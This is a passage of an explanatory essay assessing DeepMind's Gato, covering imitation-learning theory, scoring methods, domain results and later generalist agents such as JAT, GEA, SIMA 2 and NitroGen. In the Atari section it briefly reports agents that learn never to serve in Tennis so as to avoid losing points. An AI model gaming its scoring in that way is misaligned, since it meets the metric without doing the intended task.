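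Gato had no such feedback from experts, but its recordings came from agents that were still learning, so they probably include mistakes and recoveries. The 80% filter would have removed episodes in which a mistake badly hurt the score and kept those in which the agent recovered, which is roughly the right mixture.

Recent theory shows that for discrete actions, such as button presses, compounding can disappear in some settings if training uses the log-probability loss that Gato used. For continuous actions, it can be far worse than quadratic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of smooth, deterministic imitators can grow exponentially with episode length, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance fade. The proof uses two possible systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings.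 A policy that matches the expert closely enough on the recordings will destabilise at least one of them. In the paper's test system, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy. If the system itself is unstable, like a walker that can fall over, no method that relies only on expert recordings can rule out exponential growth. Sufficiently varied expert data avoids the problem.

Gato's binned actions fall between these two cases. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analysed this set-up. With n demonstrations of H steps each, a class Π of candidate policies and a rounding error of $\varepsilon_q$, the loss for an expert whose actions are partly random is, leaving out constants and a confidence term, at most about

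$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

More demonstrations shrink the first term but do not change the second. Gato's rounding error is only about 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the growth is quadratic at worst. The result assumes that the system is stable and that similar situations lead to similar action probabilities. It also supports using Gato's plain bins rather than learned codebooks, which can look accurate on the expert's data and still fail badly in use.

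Action chunks offer another defence. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth of error in stable systems, since the policy reacts less often to its own errors. For systems without this stability, they add random noise to the expert's movements during recording, so the data includes the expert's corrections of small deviations. Neither method needs a live expert. They note that a robot's low-level controller can supply the stability if the policy issues target positions. Gato's stacking arm instead took velocity commands, where one wrong command leaves the arm displaced until a later one corrects it.

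The benefit of action chunking may not come from the chunks themselves. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting in which the error of a one-step policy can grow as $2^H$ over H steps, while chunks of length k limit the growth to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Over 40 steps, chunks of eight limit it to a factor of about 59,000 instead of a trillion. But a policy that picks single actions from an older observation gets the same reduction.

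The robot's controller also affects how often a cloned policy fails. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) showed that stiff, lightly damped settings amplify the policy's errors and soft, heavily damped ones suppress them. Two robots can therefore fail at different rates even if their policies predict the recordings equally well. For Gato, this makes the training loss a poor guide to performance, especially on long tasks where a small mistake can cause failure.

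### The ceiling set by the demonstrators

Suppose Gato avoided all these errors. For an observation o and expert policy $\pi_E$, the average loss of behaviour cloning splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid o)\big] = H(\pi_E) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first part measures how unpredictable the expert is, and training cannot change it. The second measures how much the clone differs from the expert, and it is zero only when they match. The best possible clone therefore makes the expert's mistakes as often as the expert does.

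Copying only high-scoring episodes can raise a clone's average score, but it can also lower it, because a filter based on score cannot distinguish skill from luck. Suppose half the recorded episodes contain a safe move worth 60 points, and the other half contain a gamble that pays 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A clone of all the data averages 35 points. If the expert return is 60, Gato's filter keeps episodes worth at least 48 points, which means every safe episode and a tenth of the gambles, and the clone's average rises to about 55. With a threshold of 80 points, only the lucky gambles remain, so the clone always gambles and its average falls to 10.

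Conditioning on return, as Chen and colleagues did with the Decision Transformer, has the same problem. In this example, asking for 100 points makes the model choose the gamble. Ortega and colleagues regard this as another form of self-delusion, because the user chose the score but the model treats it as evidence that the gamble will succeed. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) identifies a further problem when good play is rare in the data. For example, a chess opening might win for the few players who know the follow-up and lose for everyone else. A model asked to win will avoid it, because the opening usually precedes a loss in the recordings. Still, conditioning on return can work well in practice. DeepMind used it instead of the success filter when fine-tuning Gato on block stacking, and the fine-tuned model outperformed its expert.

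A clone can also beat the experts it copies by averaging out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. The cause was low-temperature sampling, which exaggerates the differences between the model's move probabilities. Suppose 60% of players find the best move, the rest split evenly among four bad ones, and the model learns these proportions as its probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the model plays the best move 90% of the time.

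According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a model can average out its sources' errors only if those errors are uncorrelated. Gato usually had a single specialist per task, and one agent's repeated errors do not cancel out. The paper describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can collect the knowledge of experts in different fields, or combine pieces of knowledge that no single expert had together. Gato's design fits the first of these, which gives it breadth but does not make it better at Pong than the Pong specialist.

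Other methods estimate how good the demonstrations are. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), Beliaev, Shih and colleagues inferred each demonstrator's skill in each situation and gave more weight to the skilled ones, which can produce a policy better than the best demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) ranks demonstrations automatically and learns a reward from the ranking. A policy trained on that reward can perform better than any demonstration in the data. Gato's main training run used only the 80% filter, so its scores should mostly be no higher than the specialists'.

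## The demonstration: what one set of weights scored on 604 tasks

Gato did mostly score below the experts it copied. To measure by how much, DeepMind ran the trained network 50 times on each simulated control task in its training data, with no fine-tuning. A run usually began with a prompt taken from a successful demonstration. DeepMind averaged the 50 results and converted the average to an expert score:

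$$\text{expert score} = 100\% \times \frac{S_{\text{Gato}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and the specialist that supplied the recordings gets 100%. With a single set of weights, Gato scored more than 50% on over 450 of the stated 604 tasks, or about three quarters of them.

Gato had trained on all of these tasks, so the test measures how well it reproduces skills from its training data, not how well it handles new tasks. Some environments do generate a new level or starting position for each run, and replaying a recording would not have been enough in those.

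### Scores by domain

Results differed widely between domains. The five in this table contain 424 of the control tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, instructions in a grid world | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab, first-person 3D world | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World, simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0% |
| Atari, standard games | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite, from camera images | 28 | 26.3% |

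On BabyAI, Gato's success rate fell below 80% on only three levels: 59% on GoToImpUnlock, 74% on Unlock and 75% on BossLevel, the hardest level. Two earlier systems, each trained on BossLevel alone with a million demonstrations, reached 77% and 90%. Gato's 75% has a standard error of about six percentage points over 50 runs, so Gato may have equalled the weaker system but probably not the stronger one.

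On Meta-World, Gato scored above 50% on 44 of the 45 tasks, above 80% on 35 and above 90% on only three. These counts are hard to reconcile with an average of 87.0%, because even if the three best tasks scored 100%, nearly all the others would have to score just below the next threshold. The counts and the average may come from different evaluations.

The DM Control Suite asks the agent to move simulated bodies, such as balancing a pole or making a figure walk. When Gato received the state of the body directly, as joint angles and similar numbers, it passed 50% on 21 of 30 tasks and 80% on 18, so it tended either to do well or to fail. When it received camera images instead, it averaged only 26.3%. This may be because a simulated body needs accurate forces at every joint, and a single frame does not show how fast a limb is moving. Images alone cannot explain the low score, because Gato did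 very well on DM Lab, which also supplies images. DeepMind ran no comparison that would isolate the cause.

The domains differ so much in size that the overall average depends on the weighting. The five scores in the table average 80% when weighted by number of tasks and 66% when each domain counts equally. DeepMind weighted domains equally when it compared models of different sizes, but the headline count weights every task equally, which favours the domains with many tasks.

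### What the 604 tasks were

The stated total of 604 tasks includes the eight text and image datasets. These have no expert or random policy, so only 596 tasks can have an expert score. The difference hardly matters, since 450 is 74.5% of 604 and 75.5% of 596.

The mix of control tasks matters more. DM Lab supplies 43% of them, and most of its levels share almost the same map. One agent, trained on only 18 levels, produced all the DM Lab recordings, so on most of these tasks an expert score of 100% means matching an agent that had never practised that level. On some levels, that could be easy to do.

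BabyAI also had a single demonstrator, the scripted bot. Together, the bot and the DM Lab agent demonstrated 300 of the 596 control tasks, and Gato scored highest in those two domains. One consistent demonstrator may be easier to copy than dozens of different ones. But Meta-World's recordings came from reinforcement learning agents, and Gato scored almost as well there, so the number of demonstrators can hardly be the whole explanation.

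DM Lab's 254 tasks probably raise Gato's headline pass rate. If Gato passed the 50% mark on all of them, it must also have passed on at least 196 of the other 342 tasks, or 57%. Its average on DM Lab was 91.4%, so it probably did pass on nearly all of those tasks, and its pass rate elsewhere was probably not far above 57%. "Over half" therefore describes the results outside DM Lab better than "three quarters", though they still show a broad range of skills for one network.

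### Human level in 23 Atari games

On Atari, Gato averaged 30.9% of the expert score, yet it matched or beat the average human score in 23 games and more than doubled it in 11. This is possible because the experts scored far higher than the average human.

DeepMind's experts on the standard games used a reinforcement learning method called Muesli. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, report a median score across 57 games of 562% to 1,041% of the human level, depending on the size of the network and how much the agent reused old experience. Their tables also make it possible to work out what expert score a human player would get:

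$$h = \frac{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

In Time Pilot, a shooting game, random play scores 3,568, the human 5,229 and Muesli 359,105. This gives

$$h = \frac{5{,}229 - 3{,}568}{359{,}105 - 3{,}568} \approx 0.5\%,$$

so Gato needed only half a percent of the expert score to draw level with the human. Pong is at the other extreme, because the human already plays almost as well as the game allows.

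| Game | Random | Human | Muesli | Human level as expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 359,105 | 0.5% |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,412 | 104,441 | 2% |
| Road Runner | 12 | 7,845 | 327,025 | 2% |
| Zaxxon | 32 | 9,173 | 65,325 | 14% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 1,213 | 62% |
| Hero | 1,027 | 30,826 | 37,161 | 82% |
| Pong | −21 | 15 | 20 | 88% |

In at least 16 of Gato's 23 games, the human level is below 31% of the expert score, assuming the experts Gato copied played about as well as the published ones.

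The same calculation shows that Gato's average of 31% combines very uneven scores. Gato reached the human level in Pong, Hero and Bowling, which took more than 80% of the expert score, so it was close to its expert in those games. Breakout, which the paper uses to illustrate which parts of the screen Gato attends to, is not among the 23 games where it reached the human level. That level is less than 4% of the expert score in Breakout, so Gato probably played it little better than at random.

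"Human level" is also a modest standard here. Atari research usually measures it by the scores of a professional tester, which Mnih and colleagues published with DQN. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses those scores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls this a beginner's baseline and reports that the median human world record is about 4,400% on a scale where the tester scores 100%.

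Two of Gato's 23 games show how little the label can mean. In Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score mostly depends on how long DeepMind lets an episode run. In Tennis, the human reference is −8 because the tester lost by eight points on average. Toromanoff and colleagues observed that agents often learn to avoid losing points by never serving. Such an agent wins no points, but its final score of 0 still beats the human reference.

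Gato did much worse on Atari than on BabyAI or Meta-World. It probably did not confuse one task with another, since every game looks different. DeepMind suggests that more parameters or training that uses the reward would help. A network of Gato's size trained only on Atari did considerably better, so the tokens and the transformer cannot explain the whole shortfall.

### Stacking shapes it had not seen

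Gato also controlled a real robot arm on a benchmark from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021). The arm takes 20 actions per second and has 20 seconds to put a red object on a blue one, with a green object in the way. The stack must still be standing when time runs out. Many of the objects have slanted sides or roll easily, and in one set the arm sometimes has to use the red object to tip the blue one over before stacking. The task is hard even for people. Four people whom DeepMind hired to steer a simulated arm with a gamepad succeeded in 46.6% of their attempts.

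The five sets of three objects in this test had shapes that did not appear in the training data. DeepMind gave Gato 200 attempts at each set, or triplet, and compared it with BC-IMP, a specialist that Lee and colleagues had trained by behaviour cloning on successful stacking episodes only. Their results also include the agents that supplied the recordings and two other policies.

| Success rate on the real robot, % | Triplet 1 | Triplet 2 | Triplet 3 | Triplet 4 | Triplet 5 | Average |
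|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 24.5 | 33.0 | 50.5 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 50.2 |
| BC-IMP | 23.0 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 77.5 | 66.0 | 49.0 |
| Agent that Gato copied | 25.0 | 39.6 | 36.5 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 51.9 |
| Agent that BC-IMP copied | 21.5 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 32.6 |
| CRR-IMP | 31.3 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 55.6 |
| Hand-written program | 36.3 | 23.0 | 34.4 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 51.2 |

Gato and BC-IMP performed about equally well, since the gap between their averages is smaller than the standard error of Gato's average, which is about 1.5 percentage points. A network that also played Atari and wrote captions could therefore stack unfamiliar shapes as well as a network that did nothing else. This is probably the most impressive result in the demonstration, because it came from a physical robot handling shapes outside the training data.

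But the two policies learned from different recordings. BC-IMP copied an early agent that succeeded only 32.6% of the time on the test shapes. It trained on only the successful episodes, about 14,400 of the 38,446 recorded, and its success rate ended up 16 points higher than that agent's. Gato copied a much stronger agent, with a success rate of 51.9%, and only roughly equalled it. A fair comparison would train both on the same data, and BC-IMP might well do better.

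CRR-IMP did better than either. It used the same recordings as BC-IMP, including the failures, and gave more weight to actions that a learned estimate rated better than usual. The hand-written program, which DeepMind had tuned on the test shapes, also matched Gato on average, mainly because it did well on the two easiest triplets.

Still, Gato did well to lose so little compared with the agent it copied. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a plain clone of their expert succeeded on 41.2% of the test triplets, against 56.0% for a student that received corrections during its own attempts, much as in DAgger. Gato was also a plain clone, but its task was easier in one respect. The agent it copied worked from camera images, as Gato did, while Lee and colleagues' expert was given the exact position of every object.

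The test uses new shapes but keeps the goal of every stacking episode in Gato's training data, simulated or real, which is to put a red object on a blue one. DeepMind also reports that an earlier version of the Gato architecture succeeded 75.6% of the time when the test shapes were in the training data, against 74.6% for BC-IMP. That result does not measure what the final set of weights could do.

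### Captions and conversation

For text, DeepMind published samples but no benchmark scores. For captions, it took the first several images from a held-out part of MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and printed the first three captions Gato generated for each. This method avoids cherry-picking, and the captions vary in quality. All three captions for a baseball picture mention baseball players. For another picture, the first caption describes a man biting a kite on a construction site and the second describes a big truck in the middle of a road. Standard measures of caption quality existed in 2022, and without them readers can't tell how far Gato was from a specialised captioning system.

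The conversations are weaker evidence because DeepMind picked them by hand. DeepMind acknowledges in the paper that Gato's replies are often superficial or factually wrong. *Apparently I’m gullible when it comes to AIs* (2022), a blog post, finds confident false statements in at least half of the published dialogues. Gato named Marseille as the capital of France, although AI Business' *DeepMind's Gato* notes that it correctly named Paris in another dialogue. Gato also listed Herbie Hancock and John Coltrane, both American, among Marseille's famous jazz musicians. It described a J. G. Ballard novel that does not seem to exist, and traced the name of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, to a roof tile at the University of Maryland.

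If these were among the better conversations, typical ones were presumably worse. The blogger also describes taking several of the inventions for fact at first, because the replies were fluent and some were true. Readers can easily come away from a few such samples with too high an opinion of the system. The samples do show that Gato could produce grammatical replies that were mostly on topic, using the same weights that moved the robot arm. Its weak answers are unsurprising because it was tiny compared with the language models of the time.

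### Side by side, or helping one another?

The demonstration shows that one network of moderate size can hold several hundred skills and usually select the right one from its input and a prompt. This was uncertain beforehand, because sharing weights had greatly lowered the Atari score of IMPALA's network. Mixing very different tasks can still hurt performance. *OmniActor* describes a later agent that both operates software through its screen and acts in physical or simulated spaces. When one model was first trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data, its performance fell. The two kinds of data helped each other in the network's early layers but conflicted in the deeper ones. With separate parameters for each kind in the deeper layers, the combined agent did better than agents trained on one kind alone. Gato shares all its layers among all its tasks, and its scores do not show how much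 the tasks interfered with one another.

*Gato's generalisation* argues that Gato's success was not a great surprise. Researchers had known for years that attention lets one network share parameters across inputs of different shapes, and that behaviour cloning often works when there are enough expert examples. Combining them at this scale still took a lot of engineering. The essay considers generalisation the part of Gato's case that remained unclear.

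Expert scores are poor evidence on that question. A short program that recognised the current task and ran the right specialist would score 100% on every control task by definition, and so beat Gato on almost all of them, even though no specialist had learned anything from the others.

DeepMind also recorded the network's internal activity halfway through its layers, using 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, and reduced the results to points on a two-dimensional map. Episodes of the same task formed clusters, and related tasks lay near each other. A task absent from the training data, swinging up a pole on a cart, landed next to another task from the DM Control Suite. This fits the idea that Gato represents similar tasks in similar ways, which it would need to do for one task to help another. But similar tasks also produce similar input tokens, which alone could create the clusters, so the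 map doesn't show whether Gato reuses what it learned on one task when it performs another.

The scores also don't measure performance on new tasks, apart from the unfamiliar block shapes. DeepMind kept four tasks out of Gato's training data but tested Gato on them only after fine-tuning. Later developers have made new tasks a more central test. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) lists its focus on new task settings among the main differences between its agent and Gato.

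## Rebuilding the generalist: Jack of All Trades and later models

DeepMind released neither Gato's weights nor its training data, so nobody outside the company could rerun the tests or try the network on something new. Comparing scores is also difficult, because Gato's are measured relative to expert play and DeepMind did not publish how well the experts played. For this reason, *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* does not compare its results with Gato's on the Procgen games. The best outside check is to build a similar model and see whether it works.

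### An open rebuild at a sixth of the size

Gallouédec and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face and several French research institutions, built Jack of All Trades (JAT), a generalist model like Gato, in 2024. They published the weights, the code, the data and the specialist agents that produced most of the data, and they describe JAT as the first fully open model of its kind. It is more than six times smaller than Gato. Training took 250,000 steps on eight GPUs over about nine days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. Gato's training took an estimated 24,600 chip-hours, but on different chips, so the comparison is rough.

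JAT learned 157 control tasks: 57 Atari games, 39 BabyAI levels, 50 Meta-World tasks and 11 tasks with simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. None of them used a real robot. JAT also trained on web text, Wikipedia, captioned pictures and questions about pictures. Unlike Gato, it uses only two vectors per timestep, receives the latest reward with each observation and needs no demonstration as a prompt. Like Gato, it learns by behaviour cloning, so it isn't trained to increase the reward.

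| Average expert score | JAT | Gato | Tasks (JAT / Gato) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 31.1% | 30.9% | 57 / 51 |
| BabyAI | 86.2% | 93.2% | 39 / 46 |
| Meta-World | 62.8% | 87.0% | 50 / 45 |

Gallouédec and colleagues warn readers to treat this comparison "with great caution", because each model's scores are relative to its own experts. In Time Pilot, for example, JAT scored 13,028 points and its expert 69,583, which gives an expert score of 14%. Muesli, the method behind Gato's Atari experts, reached 359,105 in its published results, and measured against that, JAT's expert score would be less than 3%. In some other games, such as Hero, JAT's expert was stronger. The near-tie on Atari is therefore weak evidence about which model plays better.

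JAT's results also vary widely around the averages. Without the best and worst quarters of its results, JAT averages only 14.1% on Atari. It nearly matched its experts in Boxing and Krull but got 1% in Breakout. On BabyAI the same measure is 99.0%, so a few bad failures lower its overall average there.

Even if the ranking is unclear, JAT shows that Gato's breadth in control did not depend on DeepMind's private data or on a billion parameters. A separate team with its own data and a small budget trained one set of weights that recovered much of the experts' skill in several different domains. But Gallouédec and colleagues tested JAT only on tasks it had trained on, so their results provide no evidence about new tasks.

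JAT was much less successful with language. Given "My favorite book is", it continued with "a book by the author of the book". Its captions usually get the theme of a picture right and the details wrong. These weaknesses are unsurprising in such a small model, even though most of the text and caption data was sampled ten times as heavily as the other datasets during training.

### Learning to predict observations

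Unlike Gato, JAT also learns to predict what the agent will see next. Gallouédec and colleagues measured the benefit on six tasks, using a weight κ to balance errors in observations against errors in actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

With κ, the weight on predicting observations, set to 0, the model predicts only actions, and it reached 94.5% of the expert score. With κ = 0.005, it reached 99.1%. At κ = 0.5, the highest value tested, predicting observations interfered with predicting actions, and scores fell. A small κ plausibly helps because predicting observations makes the network learn how the environment responds, which also helps it choose actions.

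The gain is real but was measured under favourable conditions. The model already performed nearly as well as its experts on the six tasks, which included Pong and closing a window. The same tasks were used both to find the best κ and to measure its benefit. It is unknown whether predicting observations would help with the many Atari games that JAT plays badly.

### Telling similar tasks apart

JAT trails Gato most on Meta-World, where it scored 0% on basketball and on picking an object out of a hole. All 50 Meta-World tasks use the same arm, sensors and controls, so Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes could not identify the task.

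Their detailed results fit this suspicion, because JAT often mastered one task and failed at its near twin:

| Task learned well | Score | Similar task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into | 99% | Sweep | 1% |
| Push | 94% | Push wall | 21% |
| Plate slide | 90% | Plate slide side | 16% |
| Handle press | 84% | Handle press side | 1% |

The model could get scores like these if it always performs the same task in each pair, regardless of which one it is given, or if the second task is harder for the model.

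Gallouédec and colleagues tested the idea more directly on ten randomly chosen Meta-World tasks. A shared model without access to the reward still scored 97.6% when averaged over the middle half of results. With the reward, it did better in 51.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. They conclude that a prompt is often unnecessary. However, the test may understate the problem. Any given pair of similar tasks has less than a 4% chance of both being among ten chosen at random from 50, and averaging the middle half leaves out the worst results, where tasks that the model confuses would show up. The average over all results did show a larger gap, which they attribute to a few tasks of this kind.

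Another way to identify the task is to give the model a written instruction such as "Open the drawer", as *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* does with its Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA). GEA succeeded in 94.7% of its Meta-World attempts, including every attempt at basketball, sweep, push wall and handle press side. It is far larger than JAT and differs from it in many other ways, so the instruction may not be the reason for its success. But GEA's results show that one shared network can learn these tasks, and a sentence is much easier to supply than the demonstration that Gato needed.

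### Starting from a pretrained model

Gato and JAT both learned everything from scratch. Researchers at Apple and Georgia Tech built GEA, published in December 2024, from LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model with 7 billion parameters. That model had already learned from large amounts of text and images.

In the first stage of training, GEA learned to imitate 2.2 million successful episodes from robot arms, simulated household robots, navigation tasks, Atari and Procgen games, and Android phone apps. The same weights handle all of these. A learned tokeniser converts any robot's continuous action into two tokens, however many joints the robot has. In the second stage, GEA trained with reinforcement learning in three of the domains while continuing to train on the recorded episodes.

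One of the three was Habitat Pick, where a simulated robot has to approach an object named in its instruction and pick it up. In houses that were not in the training data, GEA succeeded 82.5% of the time, up from 60.5% before the second stage. An earlier specialist trained only by imitation reached 29%, and one trained by reinforcement learning, with access to the object's exact position, reached 81%. The reinforcement learning in GEA's second stage also raised its score on planning household chores from 15.5% to 50.0%, and on Procgen from 36.1% to 44.0%.

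Practice in some domains may have come at the expense of others. GEA's Atari score fell from 40.3% to 32.7% during the second stage, which included no Atari. The paper wrongly counts 32.7% as a win over Gato's 30.9%. According to its appendix, GEA's score is relative to human players, while Gato's is relative to much stronger experts. Gato matched or beat people in 23 of its 51 games, and doubled the human score in 11 of those. These 23 games alone would bring its average on the human scale to about 67%, provided that it played the others no worse than randomly. Gato was probably much better at Atari than GEA.

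GEA's developers tested what the pretrained model contributed by repeating the first stage with a smaller base model of half a billion parameters, about a third of the data and fewer domains. They also tried the same network with some or all of its weights reset.

| Score, % | Habitat Pick | CALVIN (robot arm) | Procgen | Android apps | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, all domains | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
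| Pretrained, one domain only | 54.5 | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
| Only image encoder pretrained | 34.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Only language part pretrained | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| Nothing pretrained | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

Pretraining improved results enormously, mostly through the part of the model that processes images. Pretraining the language part alone helped little except on phone apps, where the agent has to read the screen. Gato showed that a network can learn control from scratch, but it trained on 512 million sequences, while each network in this experiment trained on about 10 million examples. Starting from a pretrained model seems to greatly reduce the training needed.

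Training on all domains at once beat training on a single domain on all five benchmarks, though usually by less than three points. When the developers repeated the training with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.8 and 3.3 points, depending on the benchmark. Only the 12.5-point gain on CALVIN is clearly too large to be chance.

They also used the small model to compare ways of improving a cloned policy. On Habitat Pick, reinforcement learning in the simulator raised its success rate from 57% to 83%. Training it to copy its own successful attempts lowered the rate, as did reinforcement learning from a fixed set of 10,000 recorded attempts. The benefit of practice in the simulator fits the theory of how small errors grow. But reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model never caught up with the agent that had first learned from demonstrations.

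Google DeepMind took a similar approach with an agent for 3D video games. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the company's SIMA Team, describes the agent as a version of the Gemini language model that writes keyboard and mouse commands as text. The agent learned first from recordings, mostly of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning. It uses the same weights to converse, reason in words and play, which makes it one of the closest successors to Gato's mixture of chat and action. The team had to keep some of Gemini's original training data in the mixture to preserve its ability to converse and reason.

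SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor on the ten games and research environments it trained in, and came close to experienced human players. The human scores are somewhat low because people had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and they did better without them.

### Sharing a network between screens and robots

Mixing domains caused no visible harm in GEA but large harm in *OmniActor*. Trained on robot data alone, the model completed 63.4% of the tasks in LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household jobs for a robot arm. Adding data from phone and computer screens lowered this to 50.5%. The robot data also hurt performance on screen tasks, lowering the score on a demanding Android benchmark from 73.8% to 64.7%.

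The remedy was to share only the first eight layers, where both kinds of data had pushed the weights in similar directions during training. This raised the LIBERO-90 score to 69.5% and the Android score to 77.5%, both higher than with training on one kind of data. Separating almost everything gave only 59.5% and 75.4%, so some sharing was useful. On an easier Android test, where a written instruction accompanies every step, the screen-only model still scored higher than the combined agent, 89.4% to 86.4%.

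OmniActor loses part of what made Gato interesting, because much of its network is split into two parts, one for screen tasks and one for robot tasks. Someone has to specify the kind of task before the correct part can run. The robot test used new starting positions and goal configurations, but the same robot arm.

It is unclear why mixing hurt here and not in GEA. When GEA was trained on pairs of domains, results on CALVIN and Procgen improved with the other data, while results on Habitat Pick and BabyAI often got worse. How actions are encoded may also matter, since OmniActor puts each number in a bin, much as Gato does, and GEA uses its learned codes, but neither paper tests this.

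### Games and bodies outside the training data

A shared network can do well on all these tests without being tried on an unfamiliar game or robot body. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats sharing weights across games and transferring to an unseen game as separate achievements. Recent game agents have made much more progress on sharing weights than on transfer.

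Of these models, NitroGen covers the most games. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained this single network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Ordinary gameplay videos don't record which buttons the player pressed, so the team looked for videos that display the player's gamepad in a corner of the picture. A second network read the button presses from this display correctly in 96% of frames. The team also had to discard stretches with little input, because otherwise the agent too often did nothing.

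NitroGen takes a single frame as input and predicts a chunk of 16 actions. Adding earlier frames did not help. Every game uses the same format of 16 buttons and four joystick values, so the agent in effect controls only one body. It cannot follow instructions or converse.

To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left a game out of the training data, fine-tuned the network on that game, and compared it with an identical network trained on the game from scratch. Earlier training raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in one game, a dungeon game viewed from above, and 25% in the other, a 3D role-playing game. These are relative gains, so going from 40% to 44% counts as 10%. In the role-playing game, with 30 hours of data, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks peculiar to that game. The network had learned skills useful in many action games but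 still had to learn each game's own mechanics. Since the test always included fine-tuning, it doesn't show whether NitroGen can play a new game without it.

The game also paused while NitroGen computed, which can inflate the scores of slow models. Luo and colleagues describe a comparison of models on four game benchmarks with and without pausing. When the games kept running, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model from OpenAI, fell by 34.5 points to 17.6. The score of Gamer, a dedicated game agent with 8 billion parameters, fell by 4.4 points to 29.5.

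SIMA 2's developers tested it more strictly, using games they had kept out of its gameplay training. They measured its performance in the Viking survival game ASKA and on 50 Minecraft tasks, and also tried it in photorealistic worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent could carry out non-trivial tasks in the Genie 3 worlds. Minecraft was not entirely new to the agent, because Gemini had surely read about it. ASKA is a better test because it came out only in 2024, though it shares activities such as gathering, crafting and building with the training games. The agent always used a keyboard and mouse, so this too was a test of new environments with the same controls.

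Other results that Luo and colleagues collect suggest that transfer weakens as new tasks differ more from the training tasks. In a study of 120 training set-ups, using more varied games for training improved performance in related worlds but did little for very different ones. In another study, a model trained on two or three simple browser games was tested on two new ones. It completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, against at most 19 and 12 for other methods. No method completed the second task within the allotted steps.

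A series of benchmarks called MultiNet tests existing models on the kind of mixture of tasks that Gato learned. Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues released its data and software in *An Open-Source Software Toolkit & Benchmark Suite for the Evaluation and Adaptation* (2025). The data contains more than 1.3 trillion tokens of captions, questions about images, robot control, simulated movement and gameplay, so outside researchers now have something close in size to Gato's private collection. The first version, described in *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models on Robotic Learning Tasks* (2024), tested models offline, without letting them act, so it could not measure how their errors add up.

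MultiNet also includes one of the few tests with an unfamiliar body. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (2025) tested two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and three vision-language-action models built for robots on Procgen games, without training them on the games. All five had serious difficulty. The robot models generally did better than the general ones, which improved considerably when the prompt restricted their answers to valid actions, so part of the difficulty may be the format. Training only on robot arms gives a model no information about what a game's buttons do, so it needs an explanation or a chance to experiment.

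These models are now old, and *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) extended the benchmark to GPT-5 to test how well a model trained on web data can act without being trained to. But general models may not need to choose every button press. Luo and colleagues report that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by defeating its final boss after about 27 hours, in a single run on the Easy setting. The agents wrote 2,783 small programs that controlled their characters through a software library, instead of using the keyboard and mouse controls that SIMA 2 had to learn.

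## Controlled comparisons: when data from other tasks helps and when it hurts

A good score on an unfamiliar game or robot doesn't show which training data made it possible, so researchers train the same network on different mixtures of data and compare the results. They call the effect positive transfer if training on other tasks improves performance on the target task, and negative transfer if it worsens performance. DeepMind ran several such comparisons with Gato and found that data from similar control tasks usually helped, while text, pictures and Atari games helped little and sometimes hurt performance.

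### Four tasks Gato had not seen

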